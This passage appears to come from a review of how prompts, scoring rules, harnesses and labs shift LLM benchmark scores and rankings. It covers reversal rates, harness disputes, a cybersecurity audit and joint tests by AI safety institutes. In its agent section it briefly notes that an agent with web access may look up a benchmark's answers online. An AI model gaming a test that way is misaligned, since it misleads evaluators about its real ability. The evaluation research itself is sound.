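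Most of these models are now obsolete, but papers still cite the old figures. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for the 2023 model Llama-2-70B-chat. Studies of newer models mostly find smaller effects. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reproduced four benchmarks and found that prompt design moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points, and that the same change could help on one type of task and hurt on another. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 lost roughly 2% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, when prompts contained typos. However, the full range of meaning-preserving changes tested in *Brittlebench* lowered average performance by up to about 21%, and the variation was enough to change leaderboard rankings. Even a small effect can change which model ranks first, because leading models often score within a few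 points of each other.

### SafetyRepro's 612 cells

These experiments mostly used tests of ability. In *SafetyRepro*, Li and colleagues asked whether rankings on alignment benchmarks are steadier than rankings on ability tests. They tested three open models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B) on five benchmarks: TruthfulQA for truthfulness, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs for social bias, ToxiGen for recognising implicit hate speech, and XSTest for refusing harmless requests. Every configuration used the same 292 to 295 questions per benchmark.

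They varied four things, which they call axes:

- The template was a bare question, a question with a role ("You are a careful and honest assistant"), a detailed instruction, or a request to think step by step.
- The decoding method was greedy, which always picks the likeliest next word, or random sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7. The random scores are averages over five runs.
- The prompt contained zero, three or five solved examples.
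- The scoring path was free-form or log-probability. In free-form scoring the model writes a reply and a program searches it for the answer. In log-probability scoring the model writes nothing, and the harness takes whichever candidate answer the model considers most probable.

Free-form scoring allows 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 configurations. Log-probability scoring works only with greedy decoding, which leaves 4 × 3 = 12. Four of the benchmarks use both scoring methods and have 48 configurations each, while CrowS-Pairs has no free-form version and so has only 12. With three models, this makes 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 cells, each of which is one model's score on one benchmark in one configuration.

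For a pair of models, N+ is the number of configurations in which the first model scores higher, N− is the number in which the second does, and |C| is the number of configurations in total. The reversal rate is

min(N+, N−) / |C|

Suppose model A beats model B in 30 of 48 configurations, loses in 15 and ties in 3. The reversal rate is 15/48 = 0.31, which is the chance that an evaluator who picked a configuration at random would contradict the majority result. Two evaluators who picked different configurations at random would contradict each other with a probability of 2 × 30 × 15 / (48 × 47), or 40%. The reversal rate can't exceed 0.5, which would mean an even split. If it is zero, the usual loser never wins in any of the configurations, though it may tie.

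The table shows the highest rate among the three pairs of models, first over all configurations and then within each scoring path. The last column shows how many of the six possible orderings of the three models appeared in the grid.

| Benchmark | All configurations | Free-form only | Log-probability only | Orderings reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0.000 | 5 |
| BBQ | 0.438 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 4 |
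| ToxiGen | 0.354 | 0.361 | 0.417 | 5 |
| XSTest | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.167 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.250 | – | 0.250 | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, one pair of models came close to an even split. On XSTest, an evaluator could have produced any ranking of the three models by choosing among the settings in the grid. One of those rankings appeared only when sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

The order of these models changed easily because they perform so similarly. On BBQ, their average scores lie within about three points of each other, while each model's score varies by 36 to 53 points across the configurations. Three models of very different ability would probably have produced fewer reversals. Like Kendall's tau, the rate does not measure how far one model leads another.

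Li and colleagues checked whether the choice of questions was responsible. On TruthfulQA, they repeated four configurations with three different subsets, each containing 80% of the questions. Scores typically moved by about 1.5 points, and no pair of models strictly reversed order. This is a fairly weak test because any two such subsets share most of their questions.

The models were also quantized, with their weights stored at lower precision to fit on a consumer graphics card. When Li and colleagues repeated a small part of the grid at higher precision, the ranking stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons, although one score moved by 21 points.

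Model size may matter more. The experiment also included larger versions of Qwen and Yi, with 32 and 34 billion parameters, in four of the configurations. With the larger Qwen, the gap between the highest and lowest score shrank from 35 points to 7 on XSTest and from 22 to 4 on ToxiGen, but it grew from 49 to 63 on TruthfulQA and hardly changed on BBQ. Yi showed the same pattern. Two model families in four configurations are too few to establish a trend, but the results give no reason to expect larger models to be stable on every benchmark.

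An error in an earlier version of the experiment shows that a software fault can easily be mistaken for prompt sensitivity. When a prompt exceeded a maximum length, the harness cut off the end, which contained the question. Prompts with five solved examples were often too long, so the model received the examples but no question. After Li and colleagues fixed this and seven other faults, individual scores changed by as much as 51 points. Researchers who find that longer prompts lower scores should first check that the model received the whole prompt.

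### Is the model sensitive, or the scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring. A program that checks for an option's letter will reject a correct reply that gives the option's text instead. A different prompt might elicit the letter and raise the score without any change in the model's knowledge.

To test this, they ran seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each and scored the results in two ways. The first was the benchmark's conventional automatic method, such as log-probability scoring for multiple-choice questions. In the second, another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, reference answer and reply, and judged whether the reply matched the reference.

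On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompt templates under conventional scoring. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point when the judge scored the answers. The paper also gives a range of 0.17 (17 points) for the judged scores, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation and may be a misprint for 0.017. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. Scores for an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, also became much steadier, which suggests that newer training isn't the main reason for the improvement.

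On MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional program already recognised equivalent expressions, such as the same fraction written differently, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method. A well-written answer checker can therefore do the same job as a judge. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found that, in 140,000 replies from four models, differences in accuracy between formats depended strongly on how often a program could read the answer.

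But on the difficult science questions of GPQA-Diamond, Hua and colleagues found that the judge raised the rank correlation among the four open models only from 0.15 to 0.50. The paper's higher figure of 0.90 comes from adding three commercial models. If those are clearly stronger than the rest, they will stay near the top under any template, which raises the correlation without making comparisons between closely matched models any more stable.

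Human annotators checked the judge by grading Gemma-2's answers to 50 GPQA questions under all twelve templates. The model was right every time or wrong every time on only 52% of the questions. Its average accuracy hardly changed between templates because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. A stable average is good enough for a leaderboard, but it could hide a serious problem in a safety test. A model that refuses a dangerous request in nine wordings and complies in three is not safe, even if its overall refusal rate is the same for every wording.

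SafetyRepro partly tests the argument. If unreadable answers caused the reversals, the reversals should disappear in configurations where the program could read nearly all of the replies, but they persisted. When Li and colleagues kept only configurations with at least 95% readable replies from every model, the highest reversal rate stayed at 0.479 on TruthfulQA and 0.438 on BBQ and fell only from 0.292 to 0.282 on XSTest, where all six orderings remained. This check would not catch answers that the program read but interpreted incorrectly.

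Neither scoring path was consistently more stable. On TruthfulQA, the three models never changed places under log-probability scoring, so every reversal involved free-form replies. This supports the idea that scoring matters a great deal, but it fits poorly with the claim that log-probability scoring is a main source of instability. ToxiGen shows the opposite pattern, with a reversal rate of 0.417 under log-probability scoring and 0.361 under free-form scoring. The free-form configurations also include random decoding, so the comparison between the two paths is not exact.

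But SafetyRepro can't refute Hua and colleagues, because it never used a judge. Its log-probability path is one of the methods they blame, and its free-form path relies on pattern matching, which they also criticise. The obvious experiment is to give SafetyRepro's saved free-form replies to a judge and recalculate the reversal rates. Li and colleagues have promised to release those replies, so the models would not need to be run again. The experiment would need more than one judge, since the choice of judge was a large source of error in the benchmark that Messing examined.

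On current evidence, rigid scoring probably explains most of the swings of tens of points in a single model's accuracy on multiple-choice tests. It is a much weaker explanation for why models with similar scores swap ranks, or why individual answers change from right to wrong. An evaluator who finds a large prompt effect should read some of the failed replies before attributing the effect to the model.

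### Range, average or distribution

Sclar and colleagues recommend reporting the range of scores across plausible formats, but a range tends to widen as more formats are tried. In their data, going from ten formats to twenty would widen the spread by at least five points on about 17% of tasks. A range from ten formats is therefore not comparable with one from a hundred. FormatSpread finds the extremes with fewer evaluations by concentrating them on formats that look unusually good or bad. With 320 formats and 51,200 evaluations, its estimate was within one point of the true spread, while dividing the evaluations equally among the formats gave an estimate that was off by about four points.

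Mizrahi and colleagues prefer to choose the summary according to its use. A developer who will build a product around one fixed prompt should look at the maximum, because the developer can search for the prompt that works best. (The winning prompt then needs a test on fresh questions, since the best of 200 results is partly luck.) For a general comparison of models they recommend the average. They also propose a combined score for products in which users write their own prompts:

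combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

On one rhyming task, Falcon-7B scored 0.74 with its best instruction but averaged 0.17 across instructions. Its combined score is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32, where 0.57 is the difference between its best and average scores. A model that scored 0.50 with every instruction would have a higher combined score, 0.50, despite its lower maximum.

Averaging over paraphrases also doesn't require checking hundreds of instructions by hand, at least for rankings. When Mizrahi and colleagues put the faulty paraphrases back in, the rankings hardly changed, with Kendall's tau averaging at least 0.94 for each of the three summaries. (They left out one task, whose scoring program seems to contain an error.)

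PromptEval, the method in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024), instead estimates the whole distribution of scores across prompts. Testing 200 prompts on 1,000 questions would normally take 200,000 replies. PromptEval uses about 2,000 to 4,000, as many as two to four single-prompt evaluations, and estimates the rest. An evaluator can then report the median and the 5th percentile, the score that a model exceeds with 95% of the prompts. The 5th percentile describes bad luck with the prompt better than the minimum does, because the minimum can keep falling as more prompts are added.

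For most purposes the distribution is the most informative of the three, and estimating it takes few enough resources that there is little reason to rely on a single prompt. But none of these summaries is enough to compare two models. If model A scores between 50 and 70 and model B between 45 and 65, the ranges overlap heavily, yet A may still be five points ahead with every prompt. The evaluator has to compare the models prompt by prompt, as the reversal rate does, and should also report the size of the differences.

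### Who chooses the variants

All of these results depend on which variants the experimenter includes. Li and colleagues recalculated their rates without the step-by-step template or sampling at a temperature of 0.7, the two settings with the weakest precedent in published alignment benchmarks. The highest rate fell from 0.479 to 0.407 on TruthfulQA and from 0.250 to zero on CrowS-Pairs, but rose from 0.354 to 0.444 on ToxiGen. Removing unusual settings can make a benchmark look less stable because the remaining configurations may be more evenly divided.

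What counts as a variant isn't always obvious either. Asking the model to think step by step leaves the correct answer unchanged but gives the model room to reason. If the claim is about what a model can do with careful thought, the bare question is a poor test of it, and the difference between the two prompts is not measurement error. FormatSpread's changes to colons and spaces are much safer to treat as variants, since hardly any claim about a model depends on them, but they cover only a small part of what real users change.

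Experimenters can raise the reversal rate by adding odd prompts, or lower it by adding near-copies of a prompt that gives the ranking they prefer. Li and colleagues guarded against this by fixing the permitted settings in a dated version of their code before running the analysis, though they chose which results to highlight afterwards. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that safety studies publish the exact template, the decoding settings, the order of the items, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining their scores. These details at least let readers see what the experimenter left out.

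Even a carefully chosen set gives no estimate of how often evaluators disagree in practice. A reversal rate of 0.31 means that 31% of the listed configurations go against the majority, and a popular prompt counts as much as one that hardly anyone uses. Estimating disagreement in practice would require a sample of the prompts that evaluators actually use, and Li and colleagues state that their hand-picked grid is not such a sample.

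## Experiments that vary the harness and the scoring rule

In 2023, followers of the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of open models, noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was 49% on the leaderboard and about 64% in the paper.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap to the software. The leaderboard used EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, while Meta had adapted the code that MMLU's creators at UC Berkeley released with the test. Hugging Face added a third version, from Stanford's HELM project, and ran eight models through all three. Every version put five solved examples before each question, and the prompts differed by only a few words. For example, EleutherAI's version left out the line naming the subject and added the word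 "Choices:".

The scoring rules differed much more. Take the question about which gas makes up most of the atmosphere, where the answer is (B) nitrogen. Suppose that after "Answer:" a model gives the next word a 40% chance of being "The", 25% of being "B" and 20% of being "A", with C and D far behind. (These numbers are invented.)

- The Berkeley code compares only the four letters. B is the most probable of them, so the model gets the point.
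- HELM takes the most probable next word out of the model's whole vocabulary. That is "The", so the model gets nothing.
- EleutherAI's version compared whole answers, with the letter and the text together. If the model gives "nitrogen" a 60% chance after "B" and "oxygen" a 90% chance after "A", then "B. nitrogen" has a probability of 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 and "A. oxygen" has 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18. The model is marked as having chosen oxygen.

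Here are the scores of the eight models, in per cent:

| Model | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

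Falcon-40B ranked third under two of the rules and first under the other. Five of the 28 pairs of models swap order between the Berkeley and EleutherAI rules, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.64. LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower under EleutherAI's rule than under Berkeley's, and Falcon-40B only 3.1 points lower, while the weakest models scored higher. In generalizability theory, this is an interaction between model and harness, and adding a constant can't correct it.

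Hugging Face worried that comparing only the four letters might help weak models too much, since it rules out every other reply. There is little sign of that in the table, where the Berkeley and HELM scores never differ by more than 2.4 points, probably because the five examples had already shown the models to answer with a letter. Most of the change in scores seems to come from scoring the full text of the answers, although the small differences between the prompts may have contributed.

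EleutherAI's contributors then rewrote their implementation to match the Berkeley code, and the leaderboard began to rerun its models. So even two MMLU scores from lm-evaluation-harness may not be comparable unless both are reported with the software version.

### One model in three packages

The harnesses have matured since then, but a shared benchmark name still doesn't guarantee a shared test. As a side experiment to SafetyRepro, Li and colleagues ran Qwen-2.5-7B through lm-evaluation-harness, HELM and Inspect, the package from the UK AI Security Institute. They used the same nominal settings each time: greedy decoding, no solved examples, 300 questions and the same random seed. These are the scores in per cent:

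| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0 | 61.7 | 67.7 | 21.7 |
| BBQ | – | 91.0 | 68.3 | 22.7 |

The packages scored TruthfulQA differently. lm-evaluation-harness compared the probabilities of the full answers. HELM joined the question and its candidate answers into one text and ranked the results. Inspect labelled the answers A to D, compared the probabilities of the letters, and used a separate key to identify the letter of the true answer. A model can correctly identify a true statement but assign its exact wording a low probability, which would lower its score under the first method. The wording matters less when letters are compared, but the model has to match each letter to the right statement.

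Each package also drew its own 300 questions, and the three sets may not match. If the packages drew at random from the same pool, the choice of questions explains only a small part of the gap between the lowest and highest TruthfulQA scores. By Miller's formula, the standard errors of those two scores are 2.9 and 2.7 points, so the standard error of their difference is about 4 points. The observed difference is more than five times that.

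HELM gave a lower score than Inspect on TruthfulQA but a much higher one on BBQ, so no fixed conversion between the two packages would work. Li and colleagues present the comparison as an illustration, which seems right. The comparison covers one model, so it can't show whether the packages would rank several models differently. It also can't show how much of the 21.7 points comes from the prompt, the chat format or the scoring, because that would require editing the task definitions inside all three packages.

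Their main experiment shows that the scoring rule can have an even larger effect within one harness. Switching between free-form and log-probability scoring moved Qwen's TruthfulQA score by up to 46.8 points. A fixed pass mark would be nearly useless under these conditions, because Mistral-7B scored above 50% on TruthfulQA in exactly half of the 48 configurations of prompt, decoding and scoring.

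### Re-scoring and re-generation

The most thorough experiment of this kind is the cybersecurity audit that Berriche and colleagues published in September 2026. It tests ten models on eight benchmarks, which contain 23 tasks and 48,662 questions. The models are GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general open models and four specialised for cybersecurity.

Before running anything, the auditors compared the documentation of eight benchmarks with their published code, checking nine settings for each. The documentation and the code agreed on only 28 of the 72 settings. The documentation left 36 undefined, and in the other eight cases it conflicted with the code or the released code conflicted with itself. Anyone who reruns these benchmarks therefore has to make up part of the procedure. The auditors then checked every benchmark for 15 kinds of failure and found at least two in each.

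The experiments measured the effects of the harness and the scoring rule in two main ways. Re-scoring keeps the model's replies and changes only a later step, such as the rule for extracting an answer, so any change in the score must come from that step. Re-generation changes something earlier, such as the prompt or the maximum length, and runs the model again. This design is less exact because a new prompt may change how the model reasons as well as how it formats its answer, and some replies may differ by chance. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company may also have updated it between runs.

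The code for RedSage-Bench, a large multiple-choice test, calculates three scores from the same replies and does not name one as official. Exact match requires the reply to be the correct answer and nothing else. Prefix match accepts a reply that begins with the correct answer. The third rule searches the reply for a letter. Primus-Merged, a cybersecurity model, scored 0.3% on exact match and 80.0% on prefix match, because it usually gave the letter and then kept writing. The choice of rule also changes rankings. Foundation-Sec, another specialised model, scores 17.8 points above Llama-3.3 on exact match but 6.7 points below it on prefix match.

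Sometimes neither design was possible, so the auditors compared the affected model with the median of its unaffected peers. These estimates are less trustworthy because they assume that the affected model is as good as the others. On CyberMetric, a 500-question test, a badly worded template led Foundation-Sec to return mostly empty replies and score 1.0%. The peer comparison put the loss at 90.9 points, but the model gained 84.2 points after the auditors repaired the pipeline.

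### Three failures

RedSage-Bench sets the harness to stop the model at the first line break, which works for models that reply with one letter. Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first, so the first line break comes before any answer. The harness therefore recorded empty replies, and the model scored 0.0% regardless of its cybersecurity knowledge. With the stop sequence removed, it scored 85.9%. The main account of the repair also includes a higher length limit and a step that strips out the reasoning before the answer is extracted, so removing the stop sequence may not account for the whole gain.

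SecEval, another multiple-choice test, limits replies to five tokens (words or word fragments). The auditors ran GPT-5.4 through an Azure service that rejects any limit below 16, so all 2,189 requests failed. The evaluation code saved the error messages as replies and searched them for the letters A to D. It found the correct letter by chance in about seven cases, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. When the auditors raised the limit to 16, the model scored 81.4%.

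A score of 0.3% looks like the result of a very bad model, whereas a score of exactly zero might have made someone suspicious. Readers can't tell from the final score alone that the model never received a valid request.

**The denominator.** One task in CTI-Bench, a benchmark on cyber-threat intelligence, gives the model a description of a software vulnerability and asks for the code of the underlying weakness. Gemma-4 answered in a readable form on only 2 of the 1,000 questions, and both answers were correct. The benchmark's code leaves unreadable replies out of the total:

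correct / readable = 2 / 2 = 100%

correct / all questions = 2 / 1,000 = 0.2%

Both numbers come from the same replies, so the difference between them is due entirely to the denominator. Neither is a good estimate of Gemma-4's ability, because many of the replies were empty or strings of repeated digits, and no scoring rule could have recovered an answer from them. When the auditors generated new replies in a repaired pipeline, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

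Counting unreadable replies as errors is safer than ignoring them, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by answering only the questions it is sure of. But this rule isn't always more accurate. On a SECURE task about software weaknesses, Primus-Nemotron scored 100% on its readable replies but 9.4% when unreadable replies counted as errors. With a repaired pipeline, it scored 94.1%. Evaluators should publish the share of unreadable replies next to the score and, if the share is large, fix the pipeline before interpreting the results.

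Scoring rules can also differ because people disagree about what deserves credit, rather than because of a programming error. In one CTI-Bench task, the model has to name the group behind an attack. Llama-3.3 once answered Transparent Tribe when the recorded answer was SideCopy, a related group. The strict rule gives this answer no credit and the lenient rule gives it full credit. Over the task's 50 questions, Llama-3.3 scores 44% under the strict rule and 70% under the lenient one. An analyst looking for leads might prefer the lenient rule, but a government about to make a public accusation would prefer the strict one.

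### What standardisation did to the rankings

Berriche and colleagues then built a common harness for all eight benchmarks. It uses greedy decoding and no stop sequences, leaves enough room for the reply, and counts unreadable replies as errors. GPT-5.4 extracts and grades the answers. The questions and the recorded answers stay the same.

Nine of the ten models moved by at least three places in the ranking on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions, all four specialised models fell by three to seven places. A buyer would have much less reason to choose a specialised model under the new ranking than under the original.

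The exception was GPT-5.4, which never moved by more than one place, but only because the "original" ranking on SecEval already used its repaired score of 81.4%. With the 0.3% that the published settings produced, it would have started last and climbed nine places, making the count ten out of ten.

The table uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The first column of figures compares the original ranking with the standardised one. The second compares rankings that differ only in how the replies were generated, as the same simple program extracted the answers for both. The last compares two rankings based on the new replies, one using that program and the other using the judge.

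| Benchmark | Original against standardised | New replies only | New extraction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-CS | −0.47 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| SecEval | 0.03 | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| AthenaBench | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.99 |
| SecBench | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| CTI-Bench | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| SECURE | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| RedSage-Bench | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| CyberMetric | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

The last two columns bear on the argument of Hua and colleagues that rigid scoring causes much of the apparent instability. On AthenaBench, a set of threat-intelligence tasks, changing how answers were extracted hardly affected the order of the models, and nearly all the reshuffling came from the new replies. New replies also had the larger effect on four other benchmarks. A better judge alone would therefore not have kept the order stable. But some of the original replies were empty or were error messages,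 which no judge can grade, so these results don't show that the models' knowledge varied with the settings.

The choice of judge seems to have mattered little. GPT-5.4 was both the judge and one of the models being tested, so the auditors had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade nearly all the replies from every model except Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of the verdicts, and GPT-5.4 gave itself only 0.22 points more than Claude did. On 120 replies chosen because they were hard to grade, human annotators found GPT-5.4's verdicts correct 94% of the time.

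The size of the rank shifts needs more caution, because the repairs brought the models' scores much closer together. On CyberMetric, the original scores ran from 1.0% to 96.8% and the standardised ones from 85.2% to 96.2%. With ten models within 11 points of each other, a small difference in score can move a model several places. The auditors resampled the questions 5,000 times, and every shift of three places or more kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the samples, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the shifts. But they ran the standardised harness only once, so it's unknown how much the new ranking would change in a second run.

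The new ranking also depends on choices in the harness, so it isn't the correct one either. The auditors list four that others could reasonably make differently, including whether to use log-probability scoring. On RedSage-Bench, the scoring method can put either of two models far ahead of the other. With log-probabilities, Gemma-4 scores 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scores 59.2%. When the models write their answers and a program searches for the letter, Gemma-4 scores 45.7% and Qwen3.6 scores 85.9%.

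### Agents

The harness for a multiple-choice test mostly either hinders the model or has no effect, but an agent's harness also helps complete the task, because its scaffold supplies tools and memory.

Removing tools alone can nearly halve a score. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without them on MatSciBench, a set of materials-science problems. Both scores seem genuine, and few people would call the gap measurement error, because tools help a model solve problems just as a computer helps an engineer.

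The effect is smaller, but still present, when every scaffold offers reasonable tools. Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix problems in real software projects, made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both models from 2025. Changing the prompt and temperature had much less effect on GPQA-Diamond, a simpler test. OpenAI's gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% across several settings, and repeated runs with one setting varied about as much. According to Epoch AI, scaffolds matter most for weaker models, perhaps because stronger models can recover from a bad tool or an unclear instruction.

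Harness features that a developer designs for its own model are harder to judge. Suppose a model scores 60% on a set of long tasks in a common harness and 95% in a harness with memory features designed by the model's developer. We can't tell from the two scores how much of the 35-point difference reflects the model's own ability. If the features only let the model keep notes that any long task requires, the common harness understated what it can do. But the higher score may not carry over to other work if the developer tailored the features to this kind of task. Running rival models with features from their own developers would at least show whether this model's gain is unusually large.

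Agents also need an environment to run in, such as a virtual machine with the right software installed, and these environments can fail. When OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on SWE-bench Verified, it could run only 477 of the 500 problems. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%, depending on how it would have done on the missing 23. This is another case of the denominator problem, caused here by the infrastructure. Epoch AI judges the environment's effect to be moderate compared with the scaffold's, unless the environment is broken or lets the agent cheat. For example, an agent with web access may find the benchmark's answers online, so evaluators have to keep updating the list of blocked sites.

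### Noise, or part of the system?

Some harness effects come from clear faults, such as grading GPT-5.4 on Azure's error messages. The dispute is about the choices that remain after such faults are fixed, including tools, memory and how a program calls the model.

One view is that the harness should be held constant. If two models run in the same harness, it can't be the only reason that one scores higher. Epoch AI warns that customising the harness for each model makes direct comparison difficult and risks hill-climbing, where the developer keeps adjusting the setup until the benchmark score rises. A developer with a large budget can do a lot of this. An open, standard harness is also easier for outsiders to rerun than a commercial product that may change with the next update.

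The other side replies that a common harness isn't neutral, because it has to use features that every model supports, and some models lose more from this than others. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a simulation of customer service, through the company's own programming interface than through the common one modelled on OpenAI's. MiniMax has an interest in that figure, but the same unevenness appeared in the MMLU case, where no such interest was involved. All the models ran in EleutherAI's harness under identical rules, which lowered LLaMA-65B's score by almost five times as many points as Falcon-40B's.

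Li and colleagues conclude that a claim such as "model A is safer than model B" describes pairs of models and harnesses, not the models alone. This is correct as far as their evidence goes, but it shouldn't end the discussion, because an evaluator can test how separable the two are. The way to do it is to run each model in the other developer's harness as well as its own. Here are invented scores:

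| | Harness A | Harness B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 62 |
| Model B | 70 | 76 |

If each developer reports its model's score in its own harness, model A wins by 80 to 76. Model A wins by ten points when both models run in harness A, but loses by 14 in harness B. Averaged over both harnesses, model B leads by two. These scores support the claim that system A (model A in harness A) beats system B (model B in harness B), but neither model wins in both harnesses. If model B had scored 76 in harness A and 58 in harness B, model A would have led by four points in each, and the choice of harness would have shifted both models' scores equally. Most published comparisons contain only one harness per model, so readers can't tell whether the ranking depends on the harness.

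A common harness therefore suits research that compares models or tracks progress over time. When tracking progress, the effect of a new scaffold could otherwise be mistaken for an improvement in the model. Two or three common harnesses would be better than one, since only more harnesses can reduce the error from the interaction. Epoch AI considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models, and recommends leading products such as Claude Code for finding out what frontier systems can do.

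A company choosing a coding assistant should look at results from the developer's own harness if that harness is the one sold, because the model's performance in a harness the company will never use matters little to it. The company should still be wary of a setup that the developer built for the benchmark.

The developer's own harness is also the better starting point for a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, because an attacker doesn't have to use the standard one. Even the developer's harness gives only a lower limit on what the model can do, since someone may later build a better one. But a claim that a new model is no more dangerous than its predecessor requires running both in the same harness, which should be the strongest available for each. Testing the new model in last year's harness would hide any ability that depends on better tools.

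## Comparisons between laboratories, providers and dates

In the experiments so far, one team changed one part of the pipeline and kept the rest fixed. But most disagreements between published scores arise when two laboratories run the same benchmark on the same model, each with its own software, or when one laboratory runs it twice, some months apart.

Comparing such scores shows how much published results disagree overall, but it rarely shows the cause, because so much changes at once. Suppose laboratory 1 reports 70% and laboratory 2 reports 64%. Laboratory 2 may have a stricter answer parser, which lowers the score by nine points, and a higher limit on reply length, which raises it by three. Readers can't separate these effects using the two totals alone. If the higher limit had raised the score by nine points, the totals would have matched and nobody would have looked for a problem.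 To find the cause, the laboratories have to exchange code and read each other's transcripts.

### The safety institutes' joint tests

Several governments run AI safety institutes (AISIs) that test models themselves. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a pilot in late 2024 in which the institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore all tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They did so on behalf of the network, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

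On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams put eight solved examples in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples. The first results still differed by more than five points. After the teams compared code and logs, the Singaporean score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. The teams traced the gap to differences in answer extraction and length limits.

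The three teams also ran SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The American team scored 82.7, the Singaporean 77.5 and the British 73.3. The gap came from how the teams wrote their prompts, and debugging couldn't remove it. The American team asked the model for reasoning and spent extra time improving its instructions. But the Singaporean team gave four solved examples and the others gave none, so the results can't show how much each choice contributed.

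Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* lists shared software among the lessons of the second round, and later exercises relied on it more. The third round tested agents. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that Singapore ran the main tests of fraud and data leakage, and the other institutes graded transcripts in their own languages. For cybersecurity, the British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models with the same baseline settings, and then each team varied different settings. The statistical analysis has terms for temperature, tools, prompts and token counts but none for the institute, so it can't estimate how much results differed between the three teams.

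Laboratories that run the same evaluation software can agree closely on a score that is too low, because they share the software's faults. One hacking task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, both agents failed all ten times, and the transcripts showed an agent unable to download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's.

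In the most recent round, from June 2026, two institutes avoided this by building their pipelines separately. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve routine office tasks, six designed in Singapore and six in South Korea. In one task, an agent must schedule a meeting with another company without revealing that its own company is thinking of suing.

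Both institutes tested the same three agent models on the same tasks, with the same yes-or-no grading criteria and the same fourth model as judge and simulated user. They used different agent software and run limits (60 steps in Singapore, 150 messages in Korea). Korea connected agents to some live services that Singapore simulated. Korea's agents had to call a tool to ask the user anything, while Singapore's agents took turns with the user. Each institute ran every task ten times per model. The table shows the percentage of runs that met every criterion for correctness or for safety.

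| Tasks from | Model | Correct, Singapore's pipeline | Correct, Korea's pipeline | Safe, Singapore's pipeline | Safe, Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 38.3 | 41.7 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Singapore | B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Singapore | C | 50.0 | 43.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 |
| Korea | A | 71.4 | 70.0 | 46.4 | 40.0 |
| Korea | B | 74.5 | 66.7 | 60.0 | 52.9 |
| Korea | C | 65.4 | 50.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 |

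Model B is the safest in all four comparisons, whichever laboratory ran the tests, but the ranking for correctness changes with the laboratory. On Singapore's tasks, B comes first in Singapore's pipeline and last in Korea's. With 60 runs behind each score, the standard error of the difference between two scores is at most nine points. B's fall of 23 points between the pipelines is therefore probably real, but its gap of seven or eight points behind the other models in Korea could be due to chance.

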